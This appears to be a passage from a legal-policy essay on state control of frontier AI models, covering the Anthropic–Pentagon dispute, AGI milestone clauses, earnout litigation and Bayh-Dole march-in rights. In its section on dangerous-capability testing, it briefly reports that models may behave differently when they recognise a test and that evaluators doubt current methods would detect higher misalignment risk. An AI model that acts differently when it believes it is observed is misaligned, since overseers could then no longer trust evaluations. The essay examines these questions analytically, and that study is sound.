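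The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the models that developers keep for themselves, which would escape an approval rule that applied only at release. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, giving them a financial reason to be careful even when no official is monitoring them. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

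These are mainly powers to examine or stop a model. They would leave the weights with the developer and would not give the armed forces the right of use that Hegseth wanted.

The White House has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November 2026, so the accord's name does not refer to a capability milestone.

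Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, so breaking one is not illegal, though it may embarrass the company. Hiring an auditor does not give the government a veto over release or a copy of the weights, even if the auditor finds that a model is dangerous.

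### A government that wants fewer safeguards

People who argue for state control usually assume that officials will be more cautious than a company racing its rivals. In the Pentagon dispute, however, the government wanted to remove limits that the company wanted to keep. A government right to use the weights would have settled the dispute in favour of the government, which was the less cautious party.

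Supporters reasonably reply that "all lawful uses" is itself a limit, and that legislators whom voters can remove decide what is lawful. If surveillance law is out of date, they argue, Congress should change it, and Amodei has no better claim to write it than any other citizen. Hegseth made the democratic point more crudely when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces.

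The reply depends on Congress having acted, but Congress has mostly left the rules on autonomous weapons to the executive. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it. Secrecy also weakens accountability to voters, who cannot punish a misuse they never hear about. In practice, an "all lawful uses" term therefore transfers much of the decision from a company's executives to the defense secretary.

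The same dispute is the best evidence that officials might abuse such a power. If Lin is right, the government used a law meant for saboteurs to make an example of a critic. Even if the appeals court is right that the government acted lawfully, that means a company can lose its place in the defence supply chain for rejecting a contract term. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

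Advocates can answer that the courts checked the government. Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government had to defend its reasons in public. An outsider who thinks a developer's board is wrong to release a model can rarely get a hearing that quickly, if at all. This argument is strongest for a power to block releases under a statute with clear standards and a right of appeal, and weaker for military use, where the appeals court was reluctant to question the department's judgment during a war.

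### Lost investment and the price of a copy

Investors who fear a developer's power to end their rights at a milestone have as much reason to fear a government's power to do so. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in the litigation, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

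The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Lin replied that her injunction had prevented much of the damage. That is fair, but the exclusion under the newer statute stayed in force throughout, and the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic expected in October suggests that investors could accept losing one large customer. They might react very differently to a law that let the government take the weights.

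A president who wanted to take a developer's weights would probably need both a great deal of money and a statute. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection covers trade secrets, so it probably also covers weights that a developer keeps private. In 1952, the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime.

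A duty to hand over weights for testing is easier to defend. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides in order to sell them, and the Court held that a company has no claim if it knew at the time how officials could use the data. Congress could tell developers in advance that they must submit a frontier model's weights to evaluators if they want to release it. In 2015, however, the Court refused to apply that reasoning to raisin growers who had to give the government part of their crop. It said that raisins are ordinary produce, unlike hazardous chemicals, which the government may allow a company to sell on condition that it discloses the dangers. A developer would presumably argue that a model is more like raisins than pesticide, and the government would argue the opposite.

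An order not to release a model costs the state even less. Courts usually weigh such restrictions case by case, considering the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the kind of public interest involved. A developer that had published warnings about a model's dangers would struggle to argue that a ban was unexpected.

### Why access and restraint pull apart

A government may demand that a model be delivered quickly to its own users with few limits, or that it be contained until somebody has shown that it is safe. It can want both at once, and giving it the power to demand one can make the other power less useful.

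Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into the software that runs power grids. A regulator forbids its release, and an intelligence agency asks for a copy. If the agency gets one, pausing the model at the developer will no longer stop its use elsewhere. Once the agency relies on the model, it will also have good reason to oppose any wider halt.

In April 2026, Anthropic was limiting Mythos to selected organisations for defensive security work, and the company was excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's judgment cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos anyway.

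A right of access can also undermine inspection. A developer that has to hand over any model above a stated level of capability has a reason to test its models less thoroughly or to report the results late. Evaluators depend on information from the developer's staff, who will be less open if they think a frank report could lead to the model being used in ways they consider dangerous.

A regulator might require a developer to train a model to refuse certain tasks, while the Pentagon treats the same refusals as a supply chain risk. Congress could prevent this conflict by providing that a safeguard required by the regulator cannot count against a supplier, and by making the armed forces subject to the regulator's orders.

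Congress faced a similar conflict over nuclear power. The commission it created in 1946 came to promote the nuclear industry as well as regulate it, and in 1974 Congress split those jobs between two agencies. Putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department would separate it from the Pentagon, but both departments answer to the president, and they do not always agree. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). If a president sided with the Pentagon in a dispute over a dangerous model, the regulator could keep the model from hospitals and banks while the military kept using it.

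## Whether anyone can say that a milestone has been reached

Before a board, an investor or a government can act on a capability milestone, someone has to establish that a model has reached it. No court is known to have ruled on whether an AI system met a milestone in a contract. Delaware judges, who hear many disputes between large American companies, have decided similar questions about a surgical robot and a drug. In both cases, the buyer of a young medical company paid part of the price upfront and promised to pay the rest, called an earnout, if the product later passed certain tests.

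### A surgical robot and the wrong kind of approval

In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion for ten milestones. Eight depended on clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two on sales. For example, J&J would owe $400 million if Auris's iPlatform robot received 510(k) clearance by the end of 2021 for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure. The 510(k) route, usually the quickest, is for devices that closely resemble one already on the market.

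The FDA later told J&J to use its "De Novo" route for new kinds of device, so nobody could meet the first milestone as written. The trial judge ruled that J&J should have sought De Novo approval and treated it as equivalent. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, Justice LeGrow (2026) reversed that part of the judgment, because judges fill a gap in a contract only when the parties could not have anticipated the event. The FDA had announced before the signing that it might change the rules, so the sellers could have bargained for protection.

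J&J still lost most of the case. It had promised to give the robot the same effort as its own "priority" devices and not to let the cost of the earnouts influence its decisions. Within days of the purchase, it made iPlatform compete against its own robot, Verb. The contest set the work back, and J&J then merged the two projects. Its finance chief told the chief executive that the merged project looked better "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". The court upheld damages for the later iPlatform approvals that J&J's conduct had prevented. It also upheld a finding of fraud, because the chief executive had presented a $100 million milestone as almost certain while J&J concealed a patient's death in a related study. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

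### A drug trial with five criteria

Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million plus up to $800 million for eight milestones. It owed the first $130 million once an early trial of Syntimmune's drug succeeded, and the contract defined success by five criteria. Alexion conceded in court that three of them had been met.

One of the disputed criteria required that any antibodies patients made against the drug have no "meaningful impact" on the drug's level in the blood or on its effect, "as evidenced by total IgG reduction". (IgG is the natural antibody that the drug was designed to lower.) Alexion wanted the court to consider other warning signs too. In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2024), Vice Chancellor Zurn refused to do so. She accepted that IgG might be a poor measure of the drug's level, but the parties had chosen it as the only measure.

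The other disputed criterion required data that supported giving the drug once a week or less often in long-term studies. Syntimmune's staff had complained during the talks that the criteria looked like "a lawyer trying to define something that he does not understand", and Zurn found two reasonable readings of this one. Either the data only had to support that frequency, or they also had to show that the drug was ready for such a study. She turned to the companies' emails and drafts, which showed that Alexion had repeatedly proposed a readiness requirement and Syntimmune had rejected it, so Alexion lost on this point as well.

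Alexion stopped developing the drug in December 2021. Zurn ruled that this breached its duty to make reasonable efforts towards the other seven milestones. Nobody could know whether the drug would have met them. In a second opinion, Zurn (2025) multiplied each payment by the probability of earning it and discounted the result for time. Under this method, a $150 million payment with a 30 percent chance is worth $45 million before discounting. She awarded $180.9 million for milestones with a combined face value of $670 million.

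The sellers sued in December 2020, and in August 2026 Zurn (2026) was still settling how to calculate interest for the final order, which normally has to come before an appeal. A court can add interest to compensate a seller for late payment, but it would be much harder to compensate a company that had waited five years for access to an AI model.

The courts could look for a particular regulatory clearance or trial result, and neither had to decide whether the robot performed surgery well or the drug was a medical advance. When a buyer had obstructed its own product, they could compare the buyer's conduct with the effort it had promised.

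### Five ways to define an AI milestone

AI contracts, laws and company policies have used at least five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Who measures it | How a party could hasten or delay it | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal definition of AGI | OpenAI's board, under the 2019 contract | The board could declare early or stay silent | Probably the board's honesty, and perhaps its reading of the words |
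| Ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft accepts | Either company could dispute the method; OpenAI could change its prices, spending or forecasts | Whether the board followed the method |
| Expert panel | Outside experts, once OpenAI declares AGI | OpenAI could decline to declare; either company might prolong the appointments | Often only whether the panel was impartial and answered the right question |
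| Amount of computing power | Whoever trains the model, with records that a cloud provider may be able to check | A developer could stop just below the limit | Logs and arithmetic |
| Dangerous capability | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers | The developer could test more or less thoroughly | Little, unless a contract or statute makes the policy binding |

### OpenAI's definition applied to the systems of late 2026

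The definition in the 2019 contract, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", contains no test, deadline or unit of measurement, and a judge would have to decide what almost every word means.

The best evidence on whether AI systems are "highly autonomous" comes from software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But people still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute,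 according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). One judge might decide that a supervised system can still be highly autonomous, since human employees have managers too, while another might decide that a system is not *highly* autonomous if people have to help with most of its work.

On a strict reading of the singular "system," the abilities of Waymo's software and Claude do not count together. Waymo found that its driverless cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Driving is a very common job, but Waymo's software cannot prepare a tax return, and Claude does not drive Waymo's cars. A team of Claude agents sharing one set of weights is a harder case, but it probably counts as one system.

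**"Outperforms humans."** AI can now surpass the best human specialists in parts of mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Reliability is less impressive. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that on a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. An employer might prefer a slower worker who admits ignorance. The definition also doesn't specify whether the human is an average worker or an expert, or whether that person may use AI, which matters because Claude could easily beat a programmer working alone but lose to one who uses Claude.

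Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work can depend on whether a judge counts workers or wages. Suppose an economy has 40 office workers who earn $100,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $50,000 each. A system that outperforms every office worker but no manual worker would outperform 40 percent of the workers, who earn 57 percent of the wages.

**"Economically valuable work."** Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), and OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion. At that rate, their combined revenue would be about $108 billion a year, roughly 1 percent of what American employers pay in wages. This is weak evidence that AGI has not been reached, because competition can keep the price of even a very capable system low.

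On an ordinary reading, no system met the definition in early December 2026. Cooking, nursing and building are economically valuable, and no single system outperforms people at both those jobs and office work. If a judge read "work" as tasks done on a computer, the case would be much closer, and the judge could reasonably decide it either way on the evidence about how much humans steer the system.

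A court might never have to answer these questions. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a contract gives one party discretion over something important, Delaware courts can require that party to use it in good faith. A judge who took that approach would ask whether OpenAI's board honestly believed its declaration, not whether the declaration was correct. Honest directors could have reached either answer under such a loose definition, so Microsoft would have had difficulty proving bad faith.

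### The "five levels" paper

If a court had to interpret the definition, it would probably find the words ambiguous and look at other evidence, as Zurn did with the dosing criterion. It would consider the companies' drafts and emails, and perhaps their research.

In June 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had held back a paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which classified AI systems by stages instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. (A scale OpenAI showed its staff in July 2024 ran from chatbots, through systems that reason, act and invent, to systems that can do the work of an organisation.) People familiar with the paper told Wired that its specific statements about future abilities could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, and some said the Microsoft partnership had come up as a reason not to publish. OpenAI replied that the five levels were an early attempt at terminology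 and not a scientific research paper.

The concern was reasonable. If OpenAI had published a scale and then declared AGI when its best model was at the third of five levels, Microsoft could have asked how that model outperformed people at most work. OpenAI could have answered that the scale and the contract measured different things, but it would have been arguing against its own researchers.

Elon Musk had already used research this way against both companies. His 2024 complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non profit charter*, quotes Microsoft scientists who thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, but the words "still incomplete" clearly weakened his argument. He dropped the suit before any ruling on the point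 and later brought another, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That trial was not about the status of GPT-4.

OpenAI's legal filings could also become evidence. Its *Counterclaims* (2025) against Musk describe AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This version omits "highly autonomous" and "most economically valuable work", so a much weaker system could meet it. A judge would probably treat it as shorthand, but a party that wanted an early finding of AGI would quote it.

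Alexion's conduct shows how a company may behave once research affects a payment. Its August 2022 report on the clinical trial found that antibodies against the drug had "no impact" on the relevant measures, a phrase close to the contract's wording. In May 2023, less than two months before the court trial, Alexion reissued the report with "impact" changed to "reduction". Zurn gave the new version no weight, but a judge can do little about research that a company never publishes. An AGI clause can therefore discourage the research that the public needs to judge how capable AI has become.

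### Profits that a system could earn

Money looks like an easier trigger, and both Delaware contracts used it. Alexion would have owed $80 million if annual net sales of the drug reached $1 billion. J&J would have owed $500 million if its robotics sales reached $575 million by the end of 2022. Both tests are based on actual sales over a fixed period, taken from records that auditors already check.

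The AGI test of 2023 differed in both respects. It used profit, which depends on how a company divides its research and computing costs among products. The version that Willison quotes also required only that systems be able to earn about $100 billion, not that they had earned it. No published version gives a period for those earnings, so a system that could earn $10 billion a year would pass if the period were ten years but fail if it were five.

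OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). OpenAI could still argue that its best system was *able* to make $100 billion if the company stopped spending so heavily on the next one. Microsoft could argue that customers would leave if OpenAI did that. Judges do estimate profits that never arrived, but Zurn had records of how often similar drugs had succeeded, and no comparable record exists for a system that might be AGI.

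### A panel that nobody is known to have appointed

The October 2025 agreement relied on an independent panel to verify AGI, but leaders at OpenAI and Microsoft had recently called AGI "pointless" or "nonsensical" in public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Either company would therefore find it awkward to tell the panel that the term had a precise meaning. No public report names a panel member or mentions any appointments.

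A panel has advantages over a court. Its members can understand the technology, test unreleased models in private and perhaps decide within weeks. They also have less at stake than OpenAI's board or Microsoft. But experts cannot measure something the contract leaves undefined. Suppose each company picks one member and those two pick a chair. If the two members disagree about whether "most" refers to workers or wages, the chair must decide, with billions of dollars at stake.

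A court's power to review the panel's decision depends on the panel's legal role. American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision for a mistake of fact or law, but they can overturn it for corruption, clear bias or exceeding the arbitrator's powers. A contract can instead appoint an expert to settle a narrow factual question and leave the legal questions to a judge, which would suit a defined test. Under the 2019 definition, most of the dispute would be about what the words mean, and it could end up in court anyway.

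### Counting computation

Computing power is the easiest trigger to measure. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each piece of text processed. A model with 1 trillion weights, all active for every piece of text, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train on 20 trillion pieces. The developer can calculate this total before training starts, and a cloud company can compare it with the chips and hours it supplied.

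President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The same developer could have avoided reporting by stopping at 16 trillion pieces of text, or 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model would probably have been almost as capable. Developers can also get more ability from the same computation by improving their methods or by teaching a small model with a larger one's answers. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this problem by counting the computation used to generate artificial training data. The Act presumes that a model above its limit of 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption.

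Microsoft would have held the records needed to check the compute thresholds in the October 2025 agreement, so OpenAI would have needed a right to audit them. A judge could fairly easily resolve a dispute over whether a threshold had been crossed, but crossing it would not establish that the model can do anything in particular.

### Dangerous capabilities

The thresholds in developers' safety policies come closer to measuring what matters for public safety. One example is whether a model could substantially help a person with basic training make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly without helping someone make one, so developers rely on indirect tests such as written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and comparisons between people working with and without the model.

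These substitutes often leave the answer uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. "Cannot rule out" is a good standard for safety because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, but it would be a poor one for ending an investor's rights, since a developer could trigger the milestone by testing too little.

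Even thorough testing may leave doubt about whether a model has reached a milestone. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested.

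Rival developers have the expertise to check each other but little incentive to open their best models to a competitor. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies negotiated an agreement to test each other's models, which reached the contract stage and then collapsed. Government evaluators and independent groups are more promising, as long as they can examine models before release and have a right to see the developer's own results.

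### Writing a milestone that a court could apply

A usable AI milestone would be narrower than AGI. The parties could commission 500 sealed tasks from 20 occupations, with each task taking a qualified person about a day. A model would reach the milestone if it completed 80 percent of the tasks without human help, below a stated cost, and at least as well as professionals in their own judgment. An independent laboratory, named in the contract, would run the tests twice a year on the developer's most capable model, even if it was unreleased. These numbers are only examples. A judge could check whether the laboratory had followed the procedure.

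The Auris case shows why the parties would need a plan for replacing the test. AI benchmarks become obsolete quickly, and their tasks may appear in a model's training data. Holmes and colleagues recommend that milestones tied to a regulatory route include alternative or successor routes. An AI contract could similarly let the laboratory replace compromised tasks with new ones of the same difficulty. Without such a clause, a court might well hold the parties to a test that no longer worked.

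The parties would also need to ban obstruction. An investor that wanted to delay the milestone might withhold chips, and a developer might keep its best model away from the laboratory or train a weaker version for the test. The parties could forbid both and allow the laboratory to treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence against whoever refused. To avoid years of litigation, they could require a decision within 60 days and bar new transfers of the disputed model until then.

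A test this precise may miss what the parties care about. Zurn enforced the IgG measure even though it might not have been the most useful. An AI company could likewise lose its rights because of a model that does well on 500 tasks but poorly in ordinary offices, or keep them while a model becomes dangerous in a way none of the tasks covers. The first mistake mainly costs the companies money, and they can agree to accept that risk. Outsiders would bear much of the harm from the second, so a safety milestone needs its own tests and a lower standard of proof than a commercial one.

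## March-in rights and how they have been used

A government that wants to change who controls a model after a milestone needs a legal power to do so. The best-known American power of this kind over private technology is the march-in right, which Congress created in the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. It lets a federal agency that paid for research require the owner of a resulting patent to license the invention to someone else. No agency is known to have done so, although several have threatened to.

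### What the Act covers

Before 1980, federal agencies often kept the patents on inventions they had paid for. Companies used only about 5 percent of those patents, according to *Federal Research* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A company had little reason to spend heavily on turning a laboratory result into a product if its rivals could get the same licence. The Bayh-Dole Act lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep the patents. In 1983 President Reagan told agencies to treat large companies the same way, although the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* notes that this practice has no basis in legislation.

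The Act applies to a "subject invention", meaning one that a recipient of federal research money conceived or first got working during the funded research. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* section requires the recipient to tell the agency about the invention within a reasonable time, decide within two years of doing so whether to keep the rights, and, if it does, apply for a patent on time. If the recipient misses a deadline, the government may take ownership.

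The government also gets a permanent free licence to use the invention, or to have others use it on its behalf. But in 1999 Harold Varmus, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote that this licence "does not provide rights or access to a licensee's final product". His letter appears in KEI's *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, a list by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International. The licence does not always protect the government's suppliers either. According to Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna*, the vaccine maker Moderna tried to escape a patent suit by citing Northwestern University's licence to the federal government, which was Moderna's customer, but failed.

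### Four grounds and a long procedure

March-in goes further because it benefits third parties. Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section, the agency that funded an invention can require the patent's owner or exclusive licensee to license the invention to a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. Before doing either, the agency must find that one of four grounds applies.

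| Ground | What the agency must find | Must the order wait for appeals? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical application | The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to use, or is unlikely to do so within a reasonable time | Yes |
| Health or safety | The owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy a health or safety need | No |
| Public use | They do not satisfy a requirement for public use in federal regulations | Yes |
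| American manufacturing | The owner lacks a required promise to manufacture in the United States, or an exclusive licensee has broken it | No |

*March-In Rights Revisited*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, sets out the current procedure. The agency writes to the owner, who has 30 days to respond. Within 120 days of consulting the owner, the agency must either begin a formal case or drop the matter. The owner can then ask for a hearing, and if the two sides dispute the facts, the agency must investigate before its head decides. The owner has 60 days to challenge the decision in the Court of Federal Claims, and the case could reach the Supreme Court.

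Congress added these appeals in 1984, along with the rule that some orders must wait for them, according to KEI's *Bayh-Dole Timeline*. The statute lets a health or safety order take effect during an appeal. But GAO wrote in 2009 that under the Commerce Department's regulations, every decision against an owner would wait for the appeal, so an emergency order might also lead to a dispute over when it takes effect.

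The march-in process is slow even without an appeal. NIH took five to eight months to establish the facts in each of the first three cases it reviewed. A case at the Department of Energy took 30 months, longer than most AI models stay at the frontier.

### Four refusals

Agencies have received about a dozen requests to march in and refused them all, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026). Most were about the price of drugs or other medical technology.

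CellPro's device for processing bone marrow infringed patents that Johns Hopkins University held on federally funded research. In 1997, CellPro asked NIH for a licence, with help from Birch Bayh, one of the two former senators the Act is named after. CellPro had a strong case on health grounds because its device was the only one of its kind with FDA approval. NIH refused because Johns Hopkins and its licensees had not immediately tried to stop CellPro's sales and were making reasonable efforts to bring their own device to market. NIH also worried that helping one company would make others less willing to invest in federally funded medicine. CellPro later went bankrupt.

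**Norvir, 2004.** In December 2003 Abbott raised the price of Norvir, an HIV drug, by 400 percent. The group Essential Inventions asked NIH to let other manufacturers make it in return for a 5 percent royalty and payments into a research fund. NIH held a public hearing, the only one ever held on a march-in petition. Bayh testified on Abbott's side this time, as a lawyer at a firm that represented the company. NIH refused the petition because it found that Abbott had made the drug sufficiently available, and it said that Congress should deal with drug prices. It also refused a second Norvir petition, filed in 2012.

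In 2010, three patients petitioned NIH because Genzyme could not make enough Fabrazyme, the only treatment approved in the United States for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. The company was rationing the drug, so the petition seemed to fit the health ground much better than a complaint about price. NIH replied that Genzyme was working hard to fix its manufacturing problems and that no competitor was likely to get FDA approval before those were fixed, so a patent licence would not have given patients the drug in time.

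**Xtandi, 2016 to 2023.** Xtandi is a prostate cancer drug that came from University of California research funded by NIH and the Army. The 2016 march-in petition put its average wholesale price at $129,269 a year, and members of Congress pointed out that it cost $30,000 in Canada. A manufacturer offered federal programmes a generic version for $3 a pill. NIH refused the petition because sales were rising and it saw no evidence of a shortage. It refused another in March 2023, noting that more than 200,000 patients had used the drug, according to Morrison Foerster's *Biden Administration Proposes Novel Use of Price as Justification*.

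The 2023 refusal also said that march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, because the procedure is slow and the last of the patents was due to expire in August 2027. By that reasoning, an owner can avoid granting a licence by prolonging the dispute until the patents have little time left.

### The fight over price

The petitions about price depend on the Act's definition of "practical application", which requires, among other things, that an invention's benefits be "available to the public on reasonable terms". The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) describes two readings. Petitioners argue that a very high price is an unreasonable term, while their opponents argue that selling the product is enough to meet the definition. Bayh and his co-sponsor Robert Dole took the second view in a 2002 newspaper article, writing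 that the law "makes no reference to a reasonable price". However, the words of a statute count for more than what its sponsors say about it 22 years later, and price is an ordinary term of sale.

Administrations have changed position on whether price can justify march-in. In January 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule against marching in because of price alone. It dropped that provision in 2023, and that December it published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price under the practical application and health grounds. The draft did not define an unreasonable price, and none of its three hypothetical cases about drug development treated price as a reason to march in.

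GAO reported in February 2026 that NIST had no timeline for finishing the guidance because agencies and outside groups could not agree. About 91 percent of the 51,762 comments supported the draft, but about 98 percent of all comments followed one of nine templates, so the count reflects organised campaigning more than public opinion. All 52 comments from universities opposed the draft. Many of these universities feared that companies would stop licensing university inventions if the government could later open them to rivals.

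The guidance would probably affect few drugs. One study that GAO reviewed found that federally funded patents alone covered only 18 of the 883 new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022. A march-in licence to a federally funded patent may be useless if the product also depends on private patents.

### Harvard

On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard University, which was in a wider dispute with the Trump administration. He claimed that Harvard was "in breach of the statutory, regulatory, and contractual requirements" attached to its federal research money, Klein reported for CNN. He accused the university of disclosing inventions late, neglecting the preference for American industry and failing to put inventions to use. Lutnick said the department would start the march-in process and take ownership of inventions that Harvard had not disclosed on time. He gave the university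 until 5 September to list all its federally funded patents.

The letter had a legal weakness. Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and NIH, which is not part of the Commerce Department, funds much of the research at American medical schools. Quarles also noted that universities already use a federal database to report most of the information Lutnick wanted.

No agency is known to have completed a march-in against Harvard or anyone else. GAO reported six months after the letter that agencies had still never exercised the right. In its March 2026 briefing *Unintended Consequences*, the law firm Jones Day interpreted the letter as a sign that the administration would use the threat of march-in as leverage for purposes other than drug prices. Like the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the episode suggests that officials may use a power over technology to pressure an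 institution they are already fighting.

If the government went ahead, Harvard could argue that it had taken private property without compensation. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, an article by the law firm MBHB, argues that the usual legal test would favour Harvard, partly because the government had singled out one university after decades of leaving the right unused. The government's best answer is that Harvard accepted the conditions along with the money. This answer is fairly strong because the march-in right has been in the statute throughout and applies only to research the recipient chose to do with public funds.

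### A dead right or a useful threat

No agency has used march-in rights, even during an HIV epidemic, a drug shortage and a long campaign over prices, so a patent owner has good reason to think the power is defunct. No court has had occasion to clarify the grounds for march-in, so the first agency to try it would face years of litigation over words such as "reasonable". Agencies also told GAO in 2009 that they did not look for candidates and relied mainly on the public, including an owner's competitors, to bring them information. Officials at the Department of Energy saw little value in a power that nobody had exercised.

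Officials at NIH, NASA and the Department of Defense disagreed. GAO called the right "particularly valuable as leverage in informal discussions", in words quoted by The Pink Sheet's *Patent March-In Power*. The best evidence for this view comes from KEI's list of cases:

- In 2001 the health department used the prospect of march-in to get an open licence for research on stem cells from a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin.
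- Abbott reversed its increase in the price of Norvir for federal programmes, which covered roughly 70 percent of HIV patients on such drugs, while NIH was considering the petition.
- In 2006 the Centers for Disease Control threatened to march in on patents needed to make vaccines for avian flu.
- After the Fabrazyme refusal, NIH made the patent's owner stop trying to block a competing treatment in Europe.
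- The diagnostics company Ventana got the licence it wanted in a settlement, after the Energy Department had spent 30 months on the facts.

KEI has filed several march-in petitions, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Abbott faced bad publicity and a public hearing, and might have given way without the threat of a forced licence. Still, the concessions are too frequent to dismiss. They mostly came when an agency wanted something specific that the owner could give up without losing much. NIH also funds much of the research at the institutions it was pressing, so they would have wanted to keep its goodwill whatever the statute said. An AI company with no federal grants would have less to fear from a march-in threat.

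The government has enforced the same Act's simpler requirement that contractors disclose their inventions. Campbell Plastics, a small contractor, developed part of a gas mask for the Army but did not disclose its invention properly. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the Army's decision to take ownership of the invention. The Army only had to show that the contractor had not met the disclosure requirement, which is much easier than proving that a health need remains unmet or that a price is unreasonable. The Army also gained from enforcing the rule and did not have to choose a new licensee or predict the effect on an industry.

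NIH's experience with price conditions is less encouraging. From 1989 it required companies licensing its inventions or doing joint research with it to accept a reasonable-pricing clause. It dropped the clause in 1995 under pressure from drug and biotechnology companies. The government might therefore drop a condition that both sides have signed if it needs the company's cooperation more than it wants the condition.

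### Applying the Act to a frontier model

Suppose a university researcher with a National Science Foundation grant invents a method that halves the computation needed to train a large model. The university patents the method and gives a developer an exclusive licence. The developer spends $5 billion of private money on a frontier model trained with it, and keeps the weights secret.

**Was there federal funding?** The government funded the method but not the model. Most frontier models lack even this link to federal funding, or have it only through older academic research that anyone may use. Selling a finished model to the government does not create the link, because the invention has to arise from the funded research. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was also an "other transaction", a flexible contract that GAO notes is not always subject to the Act.

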